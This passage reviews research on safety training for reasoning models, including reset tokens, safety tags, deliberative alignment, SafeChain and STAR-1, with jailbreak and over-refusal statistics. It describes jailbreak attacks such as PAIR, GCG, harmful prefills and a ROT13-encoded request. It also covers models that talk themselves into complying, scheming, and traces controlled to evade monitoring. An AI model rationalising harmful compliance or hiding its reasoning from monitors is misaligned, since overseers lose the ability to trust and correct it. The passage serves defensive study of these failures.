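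Sel and colleagues then blocked the backtracking tokens in a trained model to measure their effect. Harmful compliance was 1% with the tokens available, 7% when the model could not backtrack in the middle of its answer, and 18% when it could not backtrack at all, compared with 24% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Since the weights stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that a judgement made after the model began writing changed the outcome. The 18% may exaggerate the effect, because a corrected violation earned the same reward as a clean answer, so training gave the model little incentive to avoid mistakes it could delete. Backtracking in the middle accounts for only 6 points of the 17-point difference between 1% and 18%, and the paper does not define where the middle starts.

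Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. The paper doesn't report an over-refusal rate. It also doesn't report how often the model made needless corrections, which would show whether the −0.5 penalty worked.

### Safety tags after each reasoning step

None of these models wrote a reasoning trace. Peng and colleagues tried Zhang's recipe on one that does, the distilled Llama-8B, as a comparison for their own method. Their method, like *Self-ReSET* (2026), teaches recovery without a special token. The model trained with Zhang's recipe gave safe answers more often than a version trained by plain reinforcement learning on two sets of jailbreak prompts (74.0% against 72.9%, and 78.5% against 68.9%). It did worse on direct harmful requests (84.4% against 96.8%) and after a prefilled unsafe trace (67.5% against 79.2%). It also helped slightly less often with harmless requests that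 look harmful.

The result after a prefilled trace is the hardest to reconcile with the token's purpose, which is to help the model recover from unsafe text. But the two models differ in their whole training method, not just the token, and a rival group trained both.

In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) taught non-reasoning chat models to write a reasoning trace with a tag, called a pivot token, after each step. The tag is safe, unsafe, or rethink, which marks the step as suspicious. Tagged steps stay in the context, so the model can read its earlier judgements as it continues, but the software hides unsafe steps from the user.

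The training traces came from the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered about 52,000 ordinary instructions and 520 harmful ones and tagged its own sentences. It mostly chose "rethink", so a separate safety classifier then assigned more exact tags. The chat models learned to imitate the tagged traces, with an extra loss for the tags:

loss = −log σ(log P(t⁺) − log P(t⁻)) = −log [P(t⁺) / (P(t⁺) + P(t⁻))]

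Here t⁺ is the correct tag and t⁻ is the opposite tag. Suppose a step about lock-picking should be tagged unsafe, and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 and "safe" 0.6. The correct tag has a quarter of the pair's combined probability, and training increases that share towards 1. The paper does not specify which tag counts as the opposite of "rethink".

This loss applies only to the label and does not reward a model for changing course after it writes "unsafe". The model can learn to change course only from the traces it imitates.

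Zhu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful prompts under three attacks: PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, GCG, and a set of hand-written jailbreaks. They also trained four of the models without the extra loss, and again without any tags. Averaged over those four models, harmful compliance was:

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 46.3% | 74.0% |
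| Traces without tags | 13.8% | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Traces with tags, no extra loss | 12.8% | 9.0% | 24.0% |
| Full method | 4.0% | 1.8% | 14.5% |

About 70% of the total reduction in harmful compliance came from traces without tags. The tags and their loss accounted for the rest, and their effect varied by model. For Llama-3-8B, they made no real difference under PAIR and GCG, where harmful compliance was at most 2% with or without them. For Vicuna-7B, they lowered harmful compliance under the hand-written jailbreaks from 82% to 37%.

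The comparison shows that training with tags helped some models, but not how. A tag could steer the steps that follow it, or learning to predict tags could make the model better at recognising harmful requests from the start. Changing a tag partway through a trace and regenerating the rest would distinguish these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues report no such test.

The paper's printed examples show tags that don't match the outcomes. Asked for a blog post on installing ransomware on cash machines, a model wrote one "for educational purposes" with no reasoning trace and tagged its text as safe. Another prompt was about how to "strangle" options to make money, which is an ordinary investment strategy. The model tagged its first step "rethink" and its second "unsafe", then wrote two steps tagged "safe" in which it planned to suggest legitimate investments. It still refused, which fits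 the earlier tags better than the later ones.

On a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, the Qwen and Mistral models kept almost all their helpfulness, but the Llama and Vicuna models tended to refuse more. The paper's conclusion that the method does not cause over-refusal is too general.

### A review between thinking and answering

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, put a single check at the end of the trace, where Yin and colleagues had found the refusal cliff. They first ran a diagnostic test in which they showed the model each harmful request that had succeeded, along with the model's own trace, and asked it to assess the safety of both. The distilled Llama-8B identified the risk in 70–88% of its failures on three sets of direct harmful requests, and in 45% on jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-8B identified it in 100% of its failures on one set, but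 it had failed on only about one prompt there.

Based on this, the researchers built a training method in which the model reviews its own trace before it answers. The review, enclosed in a pair of safety tags, covers whether the request is dangerous, whether the trace took the danger into account, and how to answer. To make a training example, the researchers first have the model respond to a harmful request as usual. They then give it the request and the trace again, with instructions to write a review and a new answer. The final example joins the original trace to the review and the new answer, so the trace may well have turned unsafe before the review begins. Examples for ordinary requests have no review.

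A DPO stage on 20,000 jailbreak prompts followed. The scoring system ranks any safe answer above any unsafe one, but safe answers score higher if they include a review, and thorough safety reasoning adds points. The scoring therefore rewards safety language even when the answer would have been safe without it.

For the distilled Llama-8B, harmful compliance fell from 35.2% to 4.4% on one set of direct requests and from 49.9% to 17.8% on jailbreak prompts. Averaged over four reasoning models, it fell from 16.2% to 3.6% on direct requests and from 27.2% to 7.8% on jailbreaks. Over-refusal hardly changed, going from 3.5% to 3.6%.

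These results are strong on both error rates, but they don't show whether the review determines the answer. The models wrote a review for nearly every harmful request and almost never for an ordinary one, so they had already sorted most requests before the review began. In the fine-tuning data, a review always followed a harmful or jailbreak request, so the opening tag could work like the "I cannot" of an older chat model and make a safe answer likely whatever the review contains.

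The models' behavior on harmless requests that look harmful counts against that reading. They sometimes started a review, concluded that the request was fine, and answered it. Forcing a review on many harmless requests, or replacing a review's conclusion with the opposite one, would show how often the review's content affects the response.

### Reading a safety judgement without retraining

*Any-Depth Alignment* does not change the model's weights. Chat models learn to refuse straight after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the method inserts that marker again partway through an answer. In one version, the software copies the text so far, adds the marker, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the user receives it and the original answer stops. Otherwise, the software discards the copied text and the original answer continues. In the other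 version, a probe reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if it detects harm.

The tests used harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written, an unmodified Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of requests on one test set, and a version trained on Qi-style recovery examples refused 58.1%. Inserting the marker alone raised the unmodified model's rate to 90.8%, and using the probe raised it to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after a 100-token prefill, but inserting the marker restored it to over 95%, even after 500 tokens.

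The marker was less effective on a distilled DeepSeek model, which often failed to refuse even though the probe still detected nearly all the harm. This fits the distinction between noticing harm and deciding to refuse. The prefills were answers from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply, so the results do not show how well either version would work inside a reasoning trace.

A check takes about 25 milliseconds because the software reuses the model's earlier computation. However, the check requires an operator who controls that software, and some harmful words may reach the user before the answer stops.

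### Is harm easier to judge once some text exists?

Zhang's hypothesis contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the text the model has already written may provide new evidence of harm, for example when a disguised request produces an openly dangerous answer. The other is that the model may benefit from a second chance to judge, even if it learns nothing new.

*Any-Depth Alignment* gives the clearest support for the first claim, with its finding that harm is easier to detect at markers inserted later in an answer. Part of that effect could reflect style, because the probe could have partly learned to recognise where the answers came from. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful answers used to train it came from the altered GPT model and the harmless ones from other collections. Style cannot explain the whole effect, though, because the probe also stopped nearly all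 attacks in which the tested models wrote the harmful text themselves.

More text helped only at these markers, where the model normally decides whether to refuse, and not at the ordinary words of the answer. This may be one reason reset tokens are hard to teach, since the model has to produce them from ordinary positions in the text.

The diagnostic test by Miao and colleagues cannot separate the two claims. They did not show the models the harmful requests again without the traces, so the improvement may come entirely from the instruction to look for risk. They also do not report how often the models found a risk in harmless requests, which matters because a model that found a risk in every request would have scored 100%.

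The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. After a needless reset, the user usually waits a little longer for an equally good answer. A needless partial backtrack may delete a correct passage. If a probe raises a false alarm, the user loses the rest of the answer.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A check every 25 tokens means 40 checks in a 1,000-token answer. If each check independently gave a false alarm 0.5% of the time, 18% of harmless answers that long would trigger at least one. In practice, the probe flagged only 0.4% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts on Gemma-2-9B. That figure appears to count only the probe's own alarms, since the unmodified model already refused 14.0% of the same prompts.

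When most requests are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a check catches 95% of those but also fires on 2% of the rest. It then raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If an alarm only makes the model reconsider, 198 people wait a second longer, but if the model refuses every flagged request, it rejects about twice as many harmless requests as harmful ones.

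## Training models to reason about written safety policies

A reset token marks where a model should judge safety again, but it doesn't give the model a standard to judge by. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains a reasoning model on the text of the company's safety rules, so that the model can recall the relevant rule in its reasoning trace and reason about it before answering. Melody Guan and colleagues developed the method for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which include o1 and o3.

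Guan and colleagues attribute many safety failures to two limits of earlier training. Chat models had to answer immediately, even when a request was difficult, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. According to OpenAI, developers had written rules but used them only to produce the labels. A model trained this way on refused burglary requests might learn that talk of locks and windows is dangerous, when the written rule is against helping someone commit a crime.

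### How the training works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. For each request, the researchers put the policy for its safety category into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model then writes a trace and an answer. A judge, which is another language model with access to the policy, scores these examples, and the researchers keep the ones that score well.

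Next they delete the policy from each example and fine-tune the model on the request, the trace and the answer. Researchers call this context distillation. Training minimises

loss = −log P(trace, answer | request)

although the model originally wrote the trace and answer from the policy and the request together. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the trained model writes without the policy what the earlier model wrote with it, apart from the examples that the judge removed. To quote a rule that it can no longer see, the model has to store the rule in its weights.

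This training may reach beyond the opening words. As Lyu and colleagues argued, a model learns little from tokens it already predicts well. A model that has never read a company's internal rule can't predict its wording well, so it learns from the quoted rule wherever the quote appears in the trace. This directly teaches the model to recite the rule, but its answer may or may not come to depend on the recitation.

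In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own traces and answers, and the same judge model supplies a reward. According to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, the judge sees the trace when it selects examples for fine-tuning, but only the request and the final answer during reinforcement learning.

| Step | Policy in the model's view? | What the judge sees |
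|---|---|---|
| Writing the examples | Yes | No judge yet |
| Selecting the examples | The model is not writing | Policy, request, trace and answer |
| Fine-tuning | No | No judge |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Policy, request and answer |

The judge does not see the trace in the last step because, as BlueDot explains, a reward that punished bad thoughts could teach the model to leave them out of the trace and still act on them.

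Hiding the trace also means that the reward can shape the reasoning only through its effect on the answer. If quoting the relevant rule midway through a trace is just as likely to lead to a good answer as repeating the user's question, reinforcement learning makes neither more common on average. Quoting the rule becomes more common where it improves answers, and stays roughly as common as it was after fine-tuning where it makes no difference. The trained model could therefore write some policy text that affects its answers and some that does not, and a reader could not tell which is which.

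Because both stages use the same judge model, any error it makes in interpreting a policy affects the examples and then the reward. BlueDot lists such compounding errors among the method's limitations.

### A borderline request, from rule to answer

A user might say they are locked out of their own house and ask how to open the back door without a key. A hypothetical safety policy might forbid instructions that help someone commit a crime, allow ordinary advice about locks, and require a safe completion in unclear cases. A safe completion helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest. OpenAI's actual policies also distinguish between complying, refusing and safe completion.

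The model first recalls the rule. It writes that the request could fall under illicit behaviour and restates what the policy forbids and allows.

The model then applies the rule to the facts. The user says the house is theirs, which the model can't verify, but nothing in the message suggests otherwise. A burglar would gain little from advice to try the other doors, call the landlord or hire a locksmith who asks for proof of address, but much more from instructions for silently defeating a particular lock.

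The model therefore chooses the safe completion and gives the advice without the lock-picking instructions. If the user had mentioned that the owners were away until Sunday, the same rule would have required a refusal. A model that applies the rule should change its answer when that detail changes, while one that merely associates locked doors with burglary might refuse both times.

When selecting examples for fine-tuning, the judge could check whether the model had recalled the right rule and applied it sensibly. In reinforcement learning, it could give a low score to a flat refusal or a lock-picking guide, but it couldn't determine whether a good answer came from applying the rule.

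OpenAI gives an example trace from o1. The user asked how a pornographic website could take payments that the police could not trace. The user encoded the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, and told the model not to print the decoded message. After decoding it, o1 writes that the request is "disallowed or borderline disallowed" and decides to check the policy. It reasons that running such a site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggests a crime, and it matches the request to a rule against facilitating wrongdoing. It briefly considers how to follow the formatting instruction, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

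In this trace, the model reaches a tentative verdict before it checks the policy, and the check then confirms that verdict. OpenAI omitted passages from the published trace, so some policy reasoning may have come earlier. The visible text doesn't show whether the policy check decided the outcome or the model was already almost certain to refuse. Regenerating the trace many times from just before the check, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with other models, would distinguish these cases.

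Decoding the request is the part of the trace most likely to have mattered, because the request is hard to recognise as harmful in its encoded form. A reasoning trace can improve safety by helping the model understand what the user wants, even if the policy discussion afterwards changes nothing.

### What OpenAI reported in 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading chat models at the time. Its main chart plots how well each model resists jailbreaks on the StrongREJECT benchmark against how well it avoids refusing the requests in XSTest, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The jailbreak score is demanding because it counts only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request.

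The o1 models improved the tradeoff between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that one error rate fell without a rise in the other. This is evidence against the explanation that training simply made the models refuse more of everything. The company also reported that o1 scored close to the maximum on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests, and that the training carried over to kinds of requests outside the training data.

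These comparisons don't isolate the effect of policy reasoning, because the models also differed in size, training data and general ability, and only o1 wrote a long trace before answering. The ablation studies, in which the researchers left out parts of the training, test the method more directly. According to the summary of them in the paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, supervising the reasoning process gave the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning on outcomes then refined its safety reasoning. Both stages therefore seem to have contributed. But fine-tuning teaches the rules, the format of the trace and the final answers together, so removing that stage can't show which of these mattered.

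The same introduction concludes that the method trains models to be "right for the right reasons". Benchmarks that score the final answer can't establish whether a model's reasons are right.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a further problem with the jailbreak results. People had essentially designed those jailbreaks for models without this training, so new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might do better. He adds that OpenAI's researchers were well aware of this.

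Mowshowitz also mentions that o1 did somewhat better when it used more computation to answer. This is some evidence that thinking contributes to safety. But when a model thinks for longer, its reasoning may differ from the first sentence onward, so the improvement could come from a better opening, a more careful reading of the request or a later policy check.

### How OpenAI describes the method now

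OpenAI has since applied deliberative alignment to more than harmful requests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a paper that stress-tested the method as a way to train models not to scheme, that is, not to covertly pursue their own aims (edmon02, *When AIs Scheme*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is more cautious than the 2024 paper. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It adds that deliberative alignment and similar techniques help, "but they are not a complete solution".

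The advantage of reasoning models has also become harder to see in OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. In earlier generations, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking followed it clearly better than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant. The later GPT-5 models in the comparison all score in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests also cover honesty, quality of work and other behavior unrelated to harmful requests, so the scores are weak evidence about refusals specifically.

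OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still cites the basic idea of the 2024 method as a reason for the model's safety. Its section on training explains that reasoning allows models to follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies, though it does not use the name "deliberative alignment". GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than its predecessors on both harmful and legitimate requests. OpenAI credits much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks to newer robustness training, in which attacker models generate adversarial prompts.

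The system card also reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, a well-phrased policy discussion in a trace is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model is better at controlling its trace.

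### The argument that policy reasoning deepens safety

The claim that this training makes safety deeper than the first few words depends on three premises:

1. In its trace, the model recalls the rule that applies to the request.
2. The recalled rule affects whether the model answers or refuses.
3. The rule still has that effect when the reasoning before it already points towards a harmful answer.

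If all of them hold, getting a model past a safe opening gains an attacker little, because the model can still recall the rule later and change course.

Whether a model recalls the right rule is the easiest part to check, since anyone with the policy and the trace can compare them. OpenAI's judge made a similar comparison when selecting training examples, and the o1 trace contains a successful recall. But a model could accurately recall a memorised rule that no longer applies, because OpenAI expects its policies to keep changing and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the Model Spec.

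The benchmark results are consistent with recalled rules affecting decisions, but they do not test this effect separately from recall. Fine-tuning on thousands of traces could also teach a model to sort requests more accurately as it reads them. The policy discussion would then follow from a decision the model had largely made already. BlueDot similarly worries that if traces do not reflect how a model reaches its conclusions, developers can't be sure that rewarding good examples reinforces the reasoning they want.

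*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) provides somewhat more direct evidence. It gives a model written rules with the request and leads it through three steps. The model considers the rules on behaviour and the rules on safety, and then revises its whole answer. Leaving out any step lowered the results, and the model did worst when it did not reason explicitly about either set of rules. Reasoning about a rule can therefore change what a model writes. However, this model was given the rules, while a model trained with deliberative alignment has to recall them. Removing a step also reduces the model's thinking time, which may explain part of the drop in results.

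The policy-trained GPT-OSS-20B shows a hint of the same effect. It settled gradually on refusing in the selected cases that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, though policy text was only one part of its traces.

A model can also recall a rule but give it no weight in its decision. Mowshowitz compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. This works well if the person already wants what the manual's writers want. Otherwise, he argues, more deliberation only helps them do the wrong thing.

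The main results do not test the premise about persistence. A jailbreak changes the request, but the model still writes its own trace from the beginning. To test persistence, researchers would have to start the model from a trace that already contains the start of a plan for a harmful answer, then check whether the model still recalls the rule and acts on it.

The training data give some reason to doubt this. The model wrote the example traces with the policy in its context, and the judge favoured traces that followed it. Traces that get partway through planning a crime before applying the policy are therefore probably rare in the data. Qi and colleagues found the same gap in older safety training.

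Reinforcement learning could fill part of the gap, but only when the model starts badly in its own traces, which the fine-tuning makes rarer.

### Student models that still give unsafe answers

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested what happens when smaller models learn policy reasoning from other models. They used seven teachers, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen and Llama models. The six students were chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had not been trained to reason. Every teacher taught every student, giving 42 combinations.

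The researchers gave a teacher model requests from STAR-41K, a dataset related to the open adaptation STAR-1, along with the safety policy for each request's category. The teacher wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each request. The researchers then removed the policies, filtered the examples and fine-tuned the student model on the remaining examples, as OpenAI had done. They also trained it with reinforcement learning.

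Pathmanathan and Huang's version differs from OpenAI's in two ways that affect what its results can show. OpenAI's model learned from traces written by a model of its own kind, while these student models imitated traces from a different and usually stronger model. Pathmanathan and Huang also used Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, as the filter, the source of reward and the judge in the final tests. As with Zhang's models, this may make the results look better than they are.

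Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but neither a teacher's size nor its safety predicted how safe its students would become. Small teachers also damaged their students' general ability. The largest student, Qwen-2.5-14B, lost 48–57% of its score on mathematics and knowledge questions when it learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

The researchers then had the students respond to each harmful prompt eight times. They compared harmful compliance for a single response with the share of prompts on which more than half of the eight responses were unsafe. A large difference between these figures means the model often gives both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any prompt, its harmful compliance for a single response is 30%, but only about 6% of prompts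 will draw harmful answers in more than half of eight attempts. If the model instead always gave harmful answers to 30% of the prompts and always refused the rest, both figures would be 30%.

The students came closer to the first pattern. For a substantial fraction of the prompts on which they failed, most of the eight responses were safe, so the outcome depended on what the model happened to write as well as on the request. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too, which is evidence that a student can learn to deliberate about safety and still give a harmful answer.

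### Choosing the response least like the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang wanted to know what distinguished the unsafe responses. They compared each trained student with its base model, here the same student before the safety training. On unsafe responses, the two models' next-token probabilities were closer together on average, as measured by the KL divergence. Their activations at the last token of the response were also more alike. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity:

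similarity = (h_trained · h_base) / (‖h_trained‖ ‖h_base‖)

Here h_trained and h_base are the vectors of activations that the two models compute at the same layer for the same text. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

This led to a way to improve safety without further training. The student writes eight responses, both versions of the model process each one, and the software returns the response with the lowest similarity. Pathmanathan and Huang used the twelfth layer in every model and compared the method with other ways of choosing a response. The table gives the average change relative to a single response on three sets of jailbreak and harmful prompts and on two tests of general ability.

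| How the response is chosen | DAN: harmful compliance | WildJailbreak: harmful compliance | StrongREJECT: harmful compliance | Mathematics score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Highest certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Highest KL divergence from the base model | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
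| Lowest similarity to the base model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| Lowest similarity, after reinforcement learning | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% | −5.3% | −9.7% |

These reductions are relative, so a student that answered 40% of the DAN prompts would still answer about 29% of them after a 28.2% reduction. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and benchmark raised the reductions to 42.2%, 47.5% and 56.3%. But that choice requires knowing the results in advance, and the researchers treat these figures as an upper bound.

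Choosing the response the model was most certain about made the results much worse. These student models seem more confident when they comply than when they refuse, which fits the idea that they learned to comply before they learned to refuse.

Pathmanathan and Huang go further and attribute the unsafe behaviour to the base model, but similarity to the base model is not enough to show this. The safety training taught the students to discuss the policy and then refuse harmful requests, so a response that does this will differ more from what the base model would have written than a compliant response will. The KL comparison covers both the trace and the answer, so it can't distinguish a student that failed to recall the rule from one that recalled it and complied with the request anyway.

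The researchers partly addressed this objection with a control experiment. They applied the same selection method to ordinary chat models, comparing each with its version before instruction training. These models have also learned to refuse, but choosing the least similar response changed harmful compliance by less than 3% on all three sets. The pattern therefore seems connected to the reasoning training, though its cause remains unclear.

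General ability falls by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in knowledge, which is more than the "minimal loss" in the paper's abstract suggests. The paper measures this loss with school-style questions, which barely test for over-refusal. A rule that favors responses unlike those of a helpful chat model might well lead to a refusal when a user is locked out of their own house.

Pathmanathan and Huang describe deliberative alignment as deep in their title, but they infer this mostly from the form of the training, in which the model reasons about policies before it answers. Their closest test of depth used PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests. PAIR succeeded on 88% of prompts against the original Llama student and 68% after the policy training. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, its success rate fell from 68% to 18%. The Qwen gain is substantial, but a student that judged rewritten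 requests better from its first sentence would show the same gain.

The students' commitment points remain unknown even with the eight responses, because the students wrote each one from the beginning and Pathmanathan and Huang did not regenerate traces from partway through.

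## Training on long examples of safety reasoning: SafeChain and STAR-1

OpenAI did not release the data it used for policy training, so researchers working with open reasoning models had to produce their own examples of safety reasoning. Many of these models started as chat models that refused most harmful requests, then learned to reason from worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. Training on these solutions weakened the refusals, even though the solutions contained nothing harmful, and restoring the refusals made the models worse at reasoning.

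### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset of long safety traces, and another on 1,000 examples from their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which every trace is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" They then asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and tested its reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

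| Model | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Huang and colleagues call the lost reasoning ability the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* defines it formally as

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ stands for the model's weights before safety training and θ for the weights after it. If performance doesn't fall, there is no tax. By this measure SafeChain cost 7.1 points and DirectRefusal 30.9, which left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from.

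The 7.1-point loss is a rough figure. Nearly half of it comes from a competition test with only 30 questions, where the model solved three fewer. The harmful score is also rough, since one of the "harmful" questions in the paper asks for a Spanish swear word.

The trade-off also varied between models. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.0 point on the science questions after SafeChain training, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8.1 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

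### Building SafeChain

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) began with 50,000 instructions, half harmful and half harmless, from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain requests and jailbreak-style prompts. A 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote five responses to each instruction, and Llama Guard checked them for safety. The researchers kept an instruction only if all five responses passed, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, 55% of which answer harmless instructions.

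The filter removes most of the requests that the teacher often answered unsafely. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request the teacher answers safely with probability α passes the filter with probability α⁵. That is 59% when α is 90%, and 3% when α is 50%.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues built WJ-40K, which pairs the same 40,000 instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5 that contain no reasoning traces. They trained two distilled models on each dataset.

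| Model and training | Safe on direct harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, none | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen-7B, WJ-40K | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-7B, SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 39.6% |
| Llama-8B, none | 46.6% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama-8B, WJ-40K | 98.1% | 97.2% | 70.0% | 17.4% |
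| Llama-8B, SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 83.2% | 40.5% |

Training on SafeChain preserved the coding ability that training on WJ-40K destroyed, but it improved safety much less. The Qwen model trained on SafeChain still responded unsafely to almost half of the direct harmful requests. The gap in safety may be somewhat smaller than measured, because Jiang and colleagues judged the trace together with the answer. A model trained only on answers probably writes a shorter trace, so there is less text that could be judged unsafe.

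Huang and colleagues note that their result contradicts the finding that SafeChain preserves reasoning. The two groups used different models and different data. The 1,000 SafeChain examples in *Safety Tax* all came from the plainly harmful requests, so that model was trained only to refuse, while more than half of the full SafeChain dataset consists of helpful responses.

Training on SafeChain can make a model less safe. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on it, the rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. One likely reason is that the 70-billion-parameter teacher was less safe than Qwen3-8B. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the teacher responded safely to only 55.3% of requests from the same test set.

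### Less thinking, and more

Before training anything, Jiang and colleagues tried changing how long the distilled models thought. They supplied an empty trace, or a trace of one short sentence saying that the model could answer without much thought. In a further setting, they let the model write its usual trace, and each time it tried to stop they removed the closing marker and could add the word "Wait". This continued until the model had tried to stop ten times or had written 10,000 tokens. The distilled Llama-8B gave these shares of safe responses:

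| Trace | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Empty | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| One short sentence | 98.1% | 70.8% |
| Extended | 61.3% | 52.0% |

Some of the gain from an empty trace is automatic, because an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe. But across the DeepSeek models, only 22.4% of responses to direct requests combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer, which is too few to explain a 53-point gain. Evidently, the model could still refuse, but thinking made it less likely to do so.

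*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how this can happen. Reasoning models made excuses for the user, such as that the request might be for a story, and then complied. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already recognised in its trace that the request was harmful. The researchers took 102 such traces, kept the text before the excusing sentence, and regenerated that sentence until it was no longer an excuse. On average, the original sentence moved the model's activations by 3.1 units towards compliance and the replacement moved them by −0.2, so a single sentence partway through a trace can change the model's internal state before it answers.

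The extended traces show that later thinking can also lead the model towards refusal, even without special safety training. In this test the model always chose its most probable token, so an extended trace begins with exactly the same text as the usual one, and any gain must come from what the model wrote after it would normally have stopped. The gain was almost 15 points on direct requests but only 3 points on jailbreaks.

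### From 41,000 prompts to 1,000 examples

SafeChain's traces contain general thoughts about law and ethics. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, wanted far fewer traces that apply written rules, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

STAR-1 starts with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing datasets. Many were near-copies, so the researchers removed any that shared long word sequences, vocabulary or meaning with another instruction, or with the prompts they planned to use for testing. That left 40,961 instructions.

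STAR-1 defines eight categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm, criminal behaviour, privacy and misinformation, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each category has a policy that states an objective and rules for responding. GPT-4o assigned every instruction to one or more categories. DeepSeek-R1 then received the instruction with the matching policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.

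GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 for safety, for whether it applied only the relevant rules, and for whether the reasoning was coherent and agreed with the answer. 2,368 examples, about 6%, scored 10 on all three.

The last step thinned out whatever was over-represented. For an example x, let p_s be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source, and p_c the share in the same category. Then

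discard score(x) = p_s · p_c if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise

An example from a source with 20% of the data and a category with 25% would score 0.05. Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed the example with the highest score until 1,000 were left.

The student model trains without access to the policy, as in OpenAI's method. Training covers the data five times in only 40 update steps, which takes 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for an 8-billion-parameter model.

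### What STAR-1 training changed

Wang and colleagues trained five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages over four safety tests and five reasoning tests.

| Distilled model | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
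| Qwen-14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
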